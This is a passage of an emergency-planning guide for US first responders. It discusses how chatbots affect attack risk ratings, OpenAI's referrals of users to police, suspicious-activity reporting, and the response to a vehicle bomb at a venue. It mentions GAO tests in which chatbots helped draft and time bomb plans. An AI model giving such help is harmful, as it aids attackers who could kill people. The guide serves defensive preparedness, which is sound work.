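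The consequences stay the same because a bomb of a given size does the same damage to the same crowd whoever wrote the plan. Planners should already be rating a reasonable worst case, in which the device works and the building is full. That case already covers the possibility that a chatbot might help an attacker choose a busier day, and both of GAO's bomb plans were timed around public events. If the county's old assessment assumed a half-empty hall, its consequence score was too low regardless of chatbots, and the planners should correct it for that reason.

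Many agencies use likelihood bands instead of numbers. If "very unlikely" covers 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and "unlikely" covers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the substation attack stays "unlikely" over the whole range. The vehicle bomb stays "very unlikely" on the main estimate and moves up a band only near the top of the range. The planners would probably keep both labels, note low confidence in the adjustment, and record that the vehicle bomb is close to the boundary between the two bands.

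The county's case for preparing rests mostly on the consequences, which were already severe, and a plan worth having at 1 in 1,400 was almost certainly worth having at 1 in 2,000. Local information, such as a credible threat against a particular convention, could raise the likelihood for that weekend by a factor of hundreds, far more than any plausible value of *u* would.

The planners should set a date to review the rating, perhaps in six months, because the models and the evidence are changing quickly. They would be justified in raising *u* if a controlled comparison showed that amateurs did much better with a chatbot than with ordinary search, or if investigators showed that a chatbot had supplied something an attacker needed and could not otherwise get. An answer to the House Homeland Security Committee's question about extremists' actual use of AI would help the county more than another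 four tests like those of spring 2026.

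## Noticing and reporting preparations for an attack

If GAO is right about how much time chatbots save, most of the saving is in research, where other people had little to notice anyway. In a hypothetical case, an attacker without a chatbot spends six weeks on research and then two weeks getting materials, traveling and looking over the site. If a chatbot cuts the research to one day, the total falls from 56 days to 15. A shopkeeper or guard still has about two weeks in which they might notice something, though that period could shrink a little too, since a chatbot can also suggest where to buy things.

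The bigger loss is probably in reports from friends and relatives. Many attackers tell someone what they intend, which threat-assessment specialists call leakage. In a 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters, 56% had leaked their intent to another person. A friend who hears about the idea three weeks into the eight-week project has five weeks to decide whether to tell anyone, but in the 15-day version the friend has about two weeks at most. People do hesitate, and in the same study someone reported the shooter's worrying behavior to police in only 41% of cases. These percentages may not apply to bombings, but the case for telling people to report quickly seems strong.

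Other warning behaviors include a growing fixation on a grievance, admiration for past attackers, and talk of having no other way out. All of these are common among people who never hurt anyone. A recent change in someone's behavior is usually a stronger warning sign than a long-standing odd habit.

Planning an attack with ChatGPT is faster than planning one with library books, but it can also leave more traces. What the planner types goes to a company's computers, where software scans it for signs of violence. Library research left almost no record that anyone would look at.

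### What people may notice at work

| Who | What they may notice | Innocent explanations | Whom to tell first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire inspector | Chemicals in amounts that the occupant's business doesn't explain | A hobby, or careless storage | Fire marshal, who tells police |
| Medic | Burns or chemical injuries that don't fit the patient's account | An embarrassing accident | Supervisor, or police where the law allows |
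| Dispatcher | Several calls about the same vehicle or site, or false alarms that seem to test the response | A faulty alarm, or a feud between neighbors | Shift supervisor, who tells police |
| Shopkeeper | A buyer who can't say what a hazardous product is for and avoids routine questions | A customer who values privacy | Local police |
| Utility worker | A cut fence, or a stranger asking which equipment matters most | Metal thieves, or an enthusiast | The utility's security office |

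Anyone who thinks an attack is about to happen or that an object is a bomb should move away and call 911. The slower route in the table is for all other reports. Many police and fire departments also have a liaison officer who works with the fusion center and can pass on a report the same day.

Medics and fire inspectors face legal limits on what they can report that shopkeepers don't. The federal health-privacy rule, HIPAA, lets a medic disclose patient information in good faith to prevent a serious and imminent threat, and many states require reports of certain wounds. An odd remark from a patient may not qualify under either rule. A fire inspector can generally report what is in plain view during a lawful inspection, but police can't use a fire inspection to avoid getting a search warrant. Agencies should settle with their lawyers what medics and inspectors can report before a crew has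 to decide on the spot.

### What goes into a report

A suspicious activity report is a formal report of behavior that may indicate preparation for an attack. (Banks file reports with the same name about suspected money laundering, but those go to the Treasury.) It should give the time and place, describe the people and vehicles, and explain what they did and why that was unusual there. It should also give the reporter's contact details and list any evidence that might soon disappear. An invented example:

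> At 2:10 p.m. on March 3, a man filmed the vehicle barriers at the convention center's north loading dock for about ten minutes. When a guard walked over, he drove off in a silver van. The guard saw the same van at the dock at 9 p.m. and wrote down the plate number. The dock cameras keep recordings for 14 days.

The last sentence is easy to forget, but it gives the investigator a deadline. "Suspicious man taking pictures, possible terrorist" would be a much worse report because it leaves out the behavior and states a conclusion the guard can't support.

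The reporter should not investigate further. Following the van or searching for the man online could alert him or get an innocent person into trouble.

### What the fusion center and the FBI do

At the fusion center, a trained analyst compares the report with a national standard. The 2015 version lists 16 kinds of behavior. Seven are crimes or close to it, such as break-ins, sabotage and threats. The other nine are often lawful behaviors, such as photography, observation, asking questions about a site and acquiring materials. The analyst also looks for other reports about the same person, vehicle or place, and decides whether the behavior is "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or another crime.

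If it is, the center shares the report through eGuardian, the FBI's system for threat reports from other agencies. A Joint Terrorism Task Force, in which FBI agents work with local police, can then check records, interview people, open an investigation or close the matter. Urgent reports go directly to the task force.

People who make a report often hear nothing more, which can make reporting seem pointless. A fire chief can reasonably ask the fusion center to confirm that it received the report and to say whether reports of that kind are useful, but can't expect details of an investigation.

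### The 2024 federal guide to extremists' use of AI

Official guidance on extremists' use of AI was available to first responders before GAO's 2026 tests. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team (JCAT) published *Violent Extremists' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* in 2024 as part of the First Responder's Toolbox, a series of short guides. JCAT brings together the National Counterterrorism Center, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and local agencies.

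The guide mentions "instructional chatbots" as a possible aid to planning and training, but it is mostly about propaganda. As of April 2024, JCAT judged that extremists were mostly using AI to produce and spread content. It cites a guide to using AI privately that an ISIS-aligned group shared in August 2023, and an AI workshop that an al-Qaeda-supported group launched in February 2024.

Its advice on reporting is the least outdated. It tells agencies to identify relevant material, document it with a clear chain of custody, assess its source and intent, and report it through a fusion center or eGuardian. An officer who finds a saved chat log should record where it came from and who has handled it since, as with any other evidence.

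The guide's most outdated advice is to identify AI-made images by looking for stray pixels and extra limbs, which image generators now produce much less often. Its definition of "violent extremists" covers only foreign extremists and people in the United States with some link to them, so it excludes attackers with purely domestic or personal motives. Agencies can ask their fusion center for newer bulletins, which may not be public.

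### How reports get from OpenAI to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from April 28, describes how the company decides whether to report a ChatGPT conversation to the police. Automated systems flag messages or accounts. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. Investigators assess escalated cases using structured risk criteria. OpenAI tells the police if the chats point to an "imminent and credible" danger to other people. The user doesn't need to have named a target, a method and a time.

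In *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on October 30, 2026, OpenAI reported making over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company said these referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots," according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's post doesn't break the figure down by country, type of threat or outcome, and it gives no earlier quarter for comparison.

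OpenAI linked to news reports on two cases. In one, it told the FBI about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Authorities accused the man of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies. The other case involved cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida.

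These two cases are weak evidence about the 200. The Brazilian arrest came 54 days before August 13, around June 20, so that referral seems to belong to the second quarter. Neither case resembles GAO's scenarios. The claim that referrals disrupt plots may still be true, since police often keep such cases quiet, but outsiders can't check it yet. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but according to Rijo it hasn't committed to including referral counts by country.

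Most local police departments will rarely see a referral. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. Even if all of them went to the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States, each agency would get one about every 22 years on average, though big cities would get more. A small department needs a simple written procedure because nobody there is likely to have handled a referral before. The procedure should include calling the FBI or the company on a number the department already has to confirm the referral, since a hoaxer could use a fake one to send armed officers to someone's home.

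Police can also request user data from OpenAI themselves. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. A detective who receives a referral should seek the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, because "I could kill him" may mean something different after forty messages about a screenplay.

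The right threshold for referring users to police is hard to set. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI staff debated whether to contact Canadian police about the attacker's chats, and the company decided not to, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). OpenAI later wrote to a Canadian minister that it would keep strengthening its referral protocol. But in 2025 many users had been angry to learn that it made any referrals, as Al-Sibai describes in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. A lower threshold would catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker but also send police to more people who were venting or writing fiction.

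Staffing limits how well any reporting threshold can work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages. OpenAI also said in September 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). And if someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company is reading the chats. Police should treat company referrals as an occasional extra source of tips, and the absence of a referral as very weak evidence that nobody is planning an attack.

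### Why most reports will be false alarms

Suppose a region has 2 million adults, and two of them prepare a bombing in a given year. Staff at large buildings report anyone who films loading docks or vehicle barriers. Say that this picks out 80% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The reports would then cover 1.6 attackers on average and about 2,000 innocent people. A reported person would have about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being an attacker, even though the rule wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand.

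Suppose analysts pursue only people who also appear in a second report, perhaps from a shop about a purchase that the buyer couldn't explain. If such reports identify half of attackers and again 0.1% of everyone else, and the two kinds of report are independent, 0.8 attackers and 2 innocent people remain. The chance that each of them is an attacker rises to about 29%. This is the best argument for sending weak reports to one place where an analyst can connect them.

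| | Attackers (average) | Innocent people | Chance that a given person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the region | 2 | About 2 million | 1 in 1 million |
| After one report | 1.6 | About 2,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| After two reports | 0.8 | About 2 | 29% |

Requiring a second report makes the analysts miss 1.2 of the 2 attackers on average, instead of 0.4. The assumption of independence is also optimistic. A building contractor might well film a loading dock and buy chemicals in the same week, so the real figure would probably be lower than 29%.

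A 1-in-1,250 chance can still justify a quick look. If an analyst needs two hours to check each report, 2,000 reports a year would take 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. That work might be worthwhile if it catches someone preparing a bombing. But if each report led to an FBI visit, agents would question about 2,000 innocent people a year. The first check should therefore be quick and unobtrusive, such as asking the venue whether it hired a photographer, and agencies should save home visits for cases with more evidence.

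By the same arithmetic, chatbot use is useless as a warning sign, because attackers are probably not much more likely than other people to use one.

### Lawful speech, photography and research

The 2015 national standard protects innocent people in two main ways. Race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, gender and sexual orientation can't be a reason for suspicion, although a report can use them to describe a particular suspect. For the nine kinds of behavior that are often lawful, the reporting agency must have specific facts suggesting that this instance is not innocent. In the invented report above, the filming alone wouldn't justify a report, but the man's departure when the guard approached and the van's return that night might.

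The Supreme Court has set a high bar for punishing speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a conviction for a threat requires at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening. These tests decide whether someone can be punished, so a remark that meets neither could still be worth reporting to police. The FBI's rules forbid it to investigate people solely for activity that the First Amendment protects.

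A few examples may help crews more than the case law:

- A post saying that the power company deserves to go bankrupt is political speech. A post that names a substation and a night is worth reporting.
- Photographing a substation from a public road is normally lawful. Cutting the fence for a better view is not.
- A student who borrows three books on the Oklahoma City bombing is doing research, and so is one who asks a chatbot about it.

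These protections don't always work. In 2004 the art photographer James Prigoff tried to photograph a well-known painted gas tank in Boston. Security guards told him to stop, and FBI agents later went to his home in California. He and four other men sued over the national standard, arguing that "reasonably indicative" sets too low a bar because federal rules for criminal intelligence databases require reasonable suspicion. A federal appeals court ruled for the government in 2019. The government argues that one observation rarely amounts to reasonable suspicion and that analysts can't connect reports they never receive. That is a fair reason to collect reports, but a weaker one for keeping them for years after a check finds nothing.

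People who prepare for attacks as part of their job can also look suspicious to a chatbot company. OpenAI announced in an October post that ChatGPT would stop reconstructing past mass attacks, including the weapons used, no matter who asks or why. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that people can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats that fixate on violence. A training officer writing an exercise should therefore expect some refusals and is better off working from official after-action reports.

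### Reviewing what a site publishes

The chatbots in GAO's tests combined information that already existed, so a venue should check what someone could learn by reading its public documents together. A schedule, a drawing of the loading dock and a list of delivery times may each be harmless alone, but a chatbot makes them much easier to combine.

Two people can do a useful first review in an afternoon, with one who knows the building and one who searches for it as a stranger would. They should look beyond the venue's own website, because detailed drawings often turn up in permit files, council papers, contractors' portfolios and old training slides. For each document, they should ask who needs it and what an attacker could learn from it that a visitor couldn't see by walking through the building.

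| Document | Who needs it | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Event schedule | Visitors, neighbors and local businesses | Public, without guard shifts or delivery times |
| Visitor floor plan | Visitors, especially disabled people planning a route | Public, showing exits and accessible routes |
| Contractor drawings | Exhibitors and builders | On request, to named people |
| Pre-incident plan | Every agency that would respond | Restricted, but easy for crews to open |

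A convention needs to publicize its schedule to attract visitors, but the venue can plan extra security for the busiest hours. Removing exits from a public floor plan would do more harm than good, because people need to find them in a fire, and fires are far more common than bombings.

A deleted document may also survive in web archives or a chatbot's training data, so the review will usually do more good by changing what the venue publishes next year than by removing old documents. If a sensitive detail is already widely available, changing the arrangement it describes, such as the delivery times, may work better than trying to hide it.

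Public bodies can't withhold a record just because it worries them. Most states' public-records laws have some exemption for security plans, but the details differ, so a city should ask its lawyers. It should also black out the sensitive parts of a document before it considers refusing the whole thing. Residents and reporters use these records to find out whether a building is safe.

Secrecy can also kill people. In 2013 a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. Federal investigators found that the firefighters hadn't known how dangerous the stored fertilizer could be. A year later the Texas attorney general ruled that the state could withhold records of where companies keep such chemicals, citing the risk of terrorism. That concern had some basis, but people who live near a depot, and especially fire crews, have a strong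 interest in knowing what is inside it.

A pre-incident plan, which an agency prepares for an emergency at a particular site, needs the most care, both to keep it private and to make sure crews can open it. It may show utility shutoffs, hazardous materials and the places where crews would gather, so it doesn't belong on a public website. Nor should anyone paste it into a public chatbot for a summary. JCAT warned in 2024 that AI tools may later train on whatever people enter. But the plan is of little use if only one captain can open it. The agency should check that a crew from the next town could open it at 2 a.m. without a phone signal.

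## Preparing for a vehicle bomb at a hotel or convention center

Planners can use figures from two real attacks, although neither quite matches GAO's scenario. On April 15, 2013, two bombs in backpacks exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring 264. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014) covers the response almost minute by minute. On May 2, 2026, a man drove a rented SUV full of explosives and propane tanks into the Multnomah Athletic Club in Portland, Oregon. Only some of the explosives went off, and nobody else was hurt.

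### The plan with the venue

The pre-incident plan should first settle who at the venue can order an evacuation. *Bomb Threat Guidance* (2024), from Secure Community Network, which handles security for Jewish communities, advises venues to name decision makers, choose places to shelter, mark several evacuation routes, and involve police and other responders in planning. A hotel needs a decision maker on every shift because the night manager may have to act before any chief arrives. The Australian Government's *Improvised Explosive Device (IED) attack* lists other early tasks for managers, such as watching the security cameras, stopping more vehicles from entering, and choosing a safe place for first aid.

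A venue's fire plan can be dangerous if there is a vehicle bomb outside. A fire alarm typically sends people out of every exit, often to an assembly point in the parking lot, and they might walk straight past the bomb. The venue needs a separate announcement that tells people which side of the building to use, and planners should work out evacuation routes for a vehicle bomb at each entrance, loading dock and garage ramp.

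Fire crews also need to know where the utility shutoffs are and which columns in a garage hold up the building. Crowd barriers are worth checking too, because they can slow rescuers. After the Boston Marathon bombing, the metal barriers along the course were hooked together, so rescuers had to climb over them or take them apart from the end of the block.

The plan should record threats against the site. The Portland driver, Bruce Whitman, had been a bartender at the club. Police first received a referral about him in early 2021, and in 2022 he said he would burn the club down, according to *Court records detail MAC attack suspect's turbulent history* (Wilson, 2026). The club warned its members by email that June. A note on the address in the dispatch system might make a crew more suspicious of a crash there, but somebody has to review these notes regularly, or dispatchers will learn to ignore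 them.

Venues without security staff can start with CISA's *Security and Resiliency Guide* (2024) and its free companion website, TRIPwire. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security.)

### The first report

At 2:49 a.m., Portland's fire department responded to a report that a vehicle had gone through the club's front entrance and caught fire, according to the Portland Police Bureau's *Man Killed in Goose Hollow Incident Identified* (2026). It sounded like a crash, and because a different driver had hit a planter and a security guard at the club 24 days earlier, another crash there may not have seemed very strange.

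The crews began pulling propane tanks out of the SUV without knowing it also held explosives. When one firefighter opened a door, a partly detonated pipe bomb fell at his feet. In De Dios's *'Simply luck': Explosives-packed SUV attack at Ore. club nearly turns catastrophic*, Sgt. Jim DeFrain, the police bomb unit's supervisor, attributes the lack of injuries to luck.

A dispatcher could help the crew recognize a possible bomb by asking the caller a few questions. Did the driver seem to aim for the building? Did anyone run from the vehicle? Can the caller see tanks or containers inside? Has anyone threatened the place? One "yes" should be enough for the crew to treat the vehicle as a possible bomb. Cars run into buildings every day, and nearly all of these crashes are accidents, so the questions have to be quick and shouldn't delay sending the first engine.

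A call-taker can learn more from a bomb threat made by phone. CISA's *Bomb Threat Checklist* (2025) has them ask where the bomb is, when it will go off and what it looks like, and write down the caller's exact words. A hotel should keep a copy at the switchboard. Anyone who finds a suspicious object should leave it alone and move away before using a phone or radio, because a transmission close to a device might set it off. Firefighters should do the same, although they are used to reporting what they see from where they stand.

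### Approach and staging

The first engine at a suspected vehicle bomb should stop well short of the vehicle, and out of sight of it if possible. JCAT's *Vehicle Borne Improvised Explosive Device (VBIED)* (2018) warns that fragments can injure or kill anyone without a very robust structure between them and the blast.

Crews that arrive later should wait at a staging area until the commander has a job for them. Just after the Boston bombs exploded, an ambulance captain ordered every crew to hold its position until commanders knew where the blasts were and how large the incident was. This caused little delay, since the first ambulance left with a patient nine minutes after the first explosion. Police also kept reminding officers by radio not to park where they would block ambulances.

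The plan should include at least two staging areas on different sides of the venue, and officers should check each one for suspicious objects before crews move in. Boston had to move its second ambulance staging area several times as new places came under suspicion.

Too many responders can also be a problem. Four days after the Boston Marathon bombing, more than 2,500 police officers converged on Watertown, Massachusetts, during the search for the second suspect. Many had come without being asked, and no one was assigned to manage them. A commander should announce early that crews without an assignment must stay away.

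### Stand-off distances

CISA's *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Card* (2025) gives two distances for each type of vehicle. Everyone within the mandatory distance must leave. The preferred distance is where people should end up, and the ring between the two is the shelter-in-place zone. The areas below are for a full circle (π times the distance squared).

| Vehicle | Mandatory distance | Preferred distance | Area within mandatory distance | Area within preferred distance |
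|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 320 ft | 1,900 ft | 7 acres | 260 acres |
| SUV or van | 400 ft | 2,400 ft | 12 acres | 415 acres |
| Small delivery truck | 640 ft | 3,800 ft | 30 acres | 1,040 acres |
| Container or water truck | 860 ft | 5,100 ft | 53 acres | 1,880 acres |
| Semi-trailer | 1,570 ft | 9,300 ft | 178 acres | 6,240 acres |

The area to evacuate grows with the square of the evacuation distance. For an SUV, the preferred distance is six times the mandatory one, so the area is 36 times as large. In a downtown with 50 people per acre (an invented figure), police would have to move about 580 people from the smaller circle or about 20,800 from the larger one. The perimeter grows only sixfold, from about half a mile to nearly three miles. Roadblocks are therefore easier to scale up than evacuation, and a commander with few officers should clear the inner circle first and work outward.

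The card's distances are based on a heavily loaded vehicle because nobody can judge the load from outside. De Dios reports a police estimate that the Portland SUV held only about 3% of the explosives the card lists for a vehicle of its size. Crews still shouldn't shorten the distance because they guess that a vehicle holds less.

Agencies should check that they all use the same card. JCAT's 2018 guide lists a mandatory evacuation distance of 640 feet for a van, but the 2025 card lists 400. If the police use one and the fire department uses the other, they will set different cordons around the same van. The newer card is the sensible default, and responders have good reason to use its delivery-truck row for a large van.

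### Evacuating or sheltering inside

If an SUV is parked at a hotel's front door, most or all of the building will usually be within 400 feet of it. Everyone within that distance has to leave by exits on the far side. A convention center may be 1,000 feet long, so people in the farthest hall could be in the shelter zone, where it is harder to decide whether to evacuate or stay inside.

Under the current card, people in the shelter zone should move to the preferred distance or, if they can't, go inside a building, away from windows and exterior walls. *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Distances*, an older federal chart, instead has everyone there take shelter immediately and warns against being outdoors, even to evacuate. This was partly because attackers have used a small explosion or gunfire to draw people to windows and doors before setting off a larger bomb.

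Whether to evacuate or shelter depends mostly on time. Walking the 2,000 feet between the current card's two distances for an SUV takes about 11 minutes at a slow 3 feet per second, and people in the open have little protection from fragments. An interior room is probably safer if the bomb might go off in the next few minutes, but leaving is better if police have an hour. Police often won't know how long they have, so a reasonable plan is to follow the card for people who can leave with buildings between them and the vehicle, and to shelter those who would have to cross open ground or can't walk far.

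On Christmas morning in 2020, a bomber's recreational vehicle in Nashville broadcast a warning, and police cleared nearby buildings before it exploded. Only the bomber died, and HSToday, a homeland-security news site, credits the police with preventing other deaths. But the street was nearly empty that early on a holiday, and evacuating a full convention center would take much longer.

If the venue evacuates before any explosion, staff should ask people to take the bags within reach, because the bomb squad has to check abandoned bags as suspicious packages.

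### Unified command and the bomb squad

The police, fire and medical commanders should meet in person at a safe place as soon as they can. LAAFCA's *CCTA Response Checklist* (2022), which Los Angeles-area fire chiefs use for coordinated terrorist attacks, has the commanders decide where to put the danger zones, staging, the casualty collection point, the treatment area and the perimeter. All the agencies need the same map, because a medical commander who puts the treatment area where police want their evidence perimeter will have to move patients later.

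In Boston, police and emergency-management leaders began coordinating on the street within moments and set up a joint command center at the Westin Hotel 39 minutes after the first bomb. No one had chosen the hotel in advance, and it lacked equipment. The city delivered phones, computers and radios at 5 p.m., about an hour and a half after the center was set up. A venue plan should list two command sites with enough power and phone lines, both outside the likely target.

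Boston's commanders also knew within 11 minutes that the bombs had left no chemical or radioactive contamination, but nobody told the hospitals. Each hospital had to decide on its own whether to decontaminate patients who might be bleeding to death. Cell networks were overloaded, although text messages and phones with priority service still worked. Someone at the command post should be assigned solely to keep hospitals informed.

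The bomb squad may take a long time to arrive, since most towns don't have their own. In Portland, a unit with members from several police and sheriff's departments responded, with help from the FBI, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, two explosive-detection dogs and a propane company. It turned to the vehicle only after a sweep of the neighborhood. Technicians then worked for 14 hours, largely with robots, according to *Police say 1 dead, multiple explosive devices found after attack* (Sherwood, Land and Wilson, 2026). One live device caused a small explosion and a fire when technicians tried to disable it at another site. Since this can happen even to trained people with robots, firefighters shouldn't move anything they suspect is a bomb.

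Crews should also ask whether the vehicle is hybrid or electric, because high-voltage batteries are an additional hazard. JCAT published separate advice on attacks involving these vehicles in 2025.

### Searching for secondary devices

After the first explosion, commanders have to assume there may be another bomb. In Boston, the second bomb exploded 13 seconds after the first, before anyone could have organized a search. Over the next five hours, the city received 61 reports of suspicious packages. Bomb technicians checked them all and found no further devices. At 3:20 p.m., ambulances moved away from part of Boylston Street because of a "confirmed" bomb that was another false alarm. It took 12 hours to clear the scene.

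If each of the 61 checks had taken one team 20 minutes, the total would have been about 20 team-hours, enough to occupy four teams for the whole five hours. A city with one team would fall far behind, so the team should start with places where people can't easily leave or are about to gather, such as the area around trapped patients, the casualty collection point, the evacuation assembly area and the command post, and check bags in empty, closed streets later.

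Unrelated incidents can look like part of the attack. Seven minutes after the first Boston bomb, the fire department heard of an explosion and fire at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, five miles away. Officials did not publicly confirm that it was an accident until the 6:30 p.m. press conference. A dispatcher should send a normal response to such a call, with some extra caution, but shouldn't strip the first scene of crews because of one report.

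### How soon medics should go in

The hardest medical decision is how soon to send medics into a place that nobody has declared safe. The hot zone is the area of direct danger. The warm zone is where police have made a quick check but some danger remains, and the cold zone is for command, staging and treatment. Ambulance crews traditionally waited in the cold zone. In protected medical entry, police escort a small team into the warm zone to stop severe bleeding and get patients out.

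The case for sending medics in early is that severe bleeding can kill in minutes, while a full search takes hours. In Boston, the last of 60 critical patients left the scene 48 minutes after the first bomb, more than 11 hours before technicians finished clearing the scene. Every patient who went from the scene to a hospital survived, but many probably would have died if medics had waited for clearance.

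Bombs endanger the crews who respond to them. In December 2008, a bomb at a bank in Woodburn, Oregon, killed two police officers, one of them a bomb technician, according to Fire Engineering's *Post-Blast Response to Explosions*. Portland could easily have had a similar result. A police escort protects medics much better from a gunman than from a bomb. The main protections against a bomb are a quick check of the area by someone trained to recognize one, a small team and a short stay.

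Federal guidance favors earlier entry. According to the Federal Register (2015), the Department of Homeland Security's 2015 guide for bombings and shootings recommends early, aggressive bleeding control; protective vests, helmets and eyewear; and closer joint management by police, fire and medical agencies. The *IED/Active Shooter Guidance Document Brief* (2015) from FICEMS, the federal committee on emergency medical services, says 39 federal bodies wrote the guide together. Kue (2020), in *Case Study*, a chapter on the Boston response, likewise concludes that ambulance crews must be trained to work in a warm zone.

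The case for early entry depends heavily on how many people it can save. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight people inside are bleeding heavily and two of them would die during a 20-minute wait for a bomb technician. Six rescuers could go in now, but a second bomb would kill three of them if it exploded. On average, early entry would save lives unless the chance of an explosion during the rescue was above two in three. Commanders should accept only a much lower risk, because a second blast could also kill patients who would otherwise live and stop the rescue. But even a 5% limit might allow entry in many cases where nobody has seen a second device.

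No such risk is worth taking if nobody inside can be saved. The Portland driver was already dead when firefighters arrived. They had to put out the fire and could not know at once that nobody else was hurt, but in hindsight they could probably have left the propane tanks for the bomb squad once the fire was out.

If a medic sees a suspected bomb near patients, the team should call to those who can walk, take anyone it can reach on the way out, and leave the way it came in. The unified command decides whether anyone goes back, with advice from a bomb technician.

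Police and medics have to agree on all this before an attack. The National Volunteer Fire Council's page *Active Shooter and Complex Attack Resources for Fire and EMS* calls for a pre-planned response by all the services but says no single model suits every community. A volunteer department whose nearest police officer is 25 minutes away can't count on an escort, so its plan should specify what medics may do without one.

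### Triage

Boston's ambulance service uses a triage method called SALT, for "sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport." Medics first ask everyone who can walk to go to a certain spot, then ask the others to wave. They first assess the people who don't move or who have an obvious threat to life. They give only quick treatment that could save a life, such as a tourniquet, before deciding how urgently each patient needs transport.

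Few patients in Boston had triage tags, the labels that show a patient's condition and treatment, because many of the first medics came on foot or by golf cart without any. Patients still got fast care, but several hospitals had trouble sorting and tracking them, which also made it harder to notify families. Keeping tags in the venue's first-aid room would be a cheap improvement. Medics should put on a simple colored ribbon first and fill in details later, so that paperwork doesn't keep patients from getting into an ambulance.

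JCAT's 2018 guide warns that the blast wave can cause delayed injuries to the lungs and abdomen. Evacuation staff should therefore tell everyone who was close to the explosion to get checked, even if they feel well.

### Getting 60 patients to hospitals

Suppose a bomb leaves 60 patients who need an ambulance. The city has 12 ambulances available, each carries two patients, and a round trip takes 50 minutes, including unloading at the hospital. Each wave takes 24 patients, so the city needs three. The waves leave 50 minutes apart, so the last 12 patients wait an hour and 40 minutes after the first wave leaves.

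Help from neighboring agencies, called mutual aid, can change this a lot:

| Vehicles | Last patients leave |
|---|---|
| 12 ambulances | 100 minutes |
| 12 ambulances, plus 6 more that arrive within 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 12 ambulances, plus 18 more that arrive at 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 12 ambulances, plus a bus for 20 people with minor injuries | 50 minutes |

The six extra ambulances take the 12 patients who would otherwise wait for a third wave. The bus helps about as much, and many cities could get one more easily. It needs a medic on board and should go to a hospital farther away, so the nearest ones stay free for the worst injuries.

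The example is optimistic because a critical patient may need a medic's full attention, which would limit the ambulance to one patient. If that were true of all 60 patients, the 12 ambulances would need five waves, and the last patient would leave after 200 minutes. The loading officer, who assigns patients to ambulances and hospitals, should therefore try to pair each critical patient with a stable one.

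Boston did far better than this example, but it had far more help in place. Sixteen ambulances were already waiting near the finish line. Six minutes after the first bomb, the ambulance service asked private companies for more, and nine of them committed another 73. That made 89 ambulances for the 118 people who went by ambulance. A large medical tent with volunteer doctors and nurses stood close to the first blast. A hotel on an ordinary evening would have none of this, so a planner shouldn't use 48 minutes as a local estimate. A better estimate would come from the number of ambulances on duty locally and a timed trip to each hospital.

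Ambulance counts also leave out many of the injured. After the Boston Marathon bombing, ambulances carried 118 of the 264 people hurt. Others went to hospital in private cars or sought care later, so the nearest hospital should expect people to arrive on their own, perhaps before the first ambulance. The ambulance service spread its patients among hospitals, and the busiest, Brigham and Women's, received 23 bombing survivors.

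Mutual aid leaves the agencies that send it with fewer ambulances for their own emergencies, such as heart attacks, so the agreement should set how many each agency will keep at home. It should also let a dispatcher request help on the first credible report of many casualties, because sending ambulances back unused is much better than requesting them 30 minutes late.

### Evidence and stranded guests

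Saving lives comes before preserving evidence, but crews can usually do both. Medics should move debris only to reach or carry a patient, and should remember what they moved. Hospital staff should keep patients' clothing and any fragments from wounds for the police. Officers should explain why they need people's belongings. In Boston, police took survivors' and witnesses' phones to copy photos and videos without explaining why, which upset some people. The venue should save its camera footage immediately, before the system records over it.

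A bomb scene can stay closed for a long time. Boston's police closed off 15 blocks, then reduced the area to 12, and Boylston Street reopened after nine days. Building inspectors could not get in to check the damaged structures because police wanted to preserve the scene, so investigators might have been working under something that was about to fall. A plan should give inspectors an escorted route. In Portland, safety concerns at first kept even the medical examiner from reaching the driver's body.

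Because guests sleep at a hotel, an evacuation could also leave hundreds of people outside without medicine, passports or coats, unable to return to their rooms that night. Boston opened a center near the finish line that helped an estimated 1,500 people find relatives, belongings or a bed. A hotel could arrange for another hotel outside its 2,400-foot circle to take in its guests, and keep an off-site copy of its guest list so that police can identify who is missing.

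### Staffing for scheduled crowds

The chatbots timed both of GAO's bomb plans to public events, which is a good reason to match staffing to the event calendar. The danger is not new, since attackers have always been able to look up event dates.

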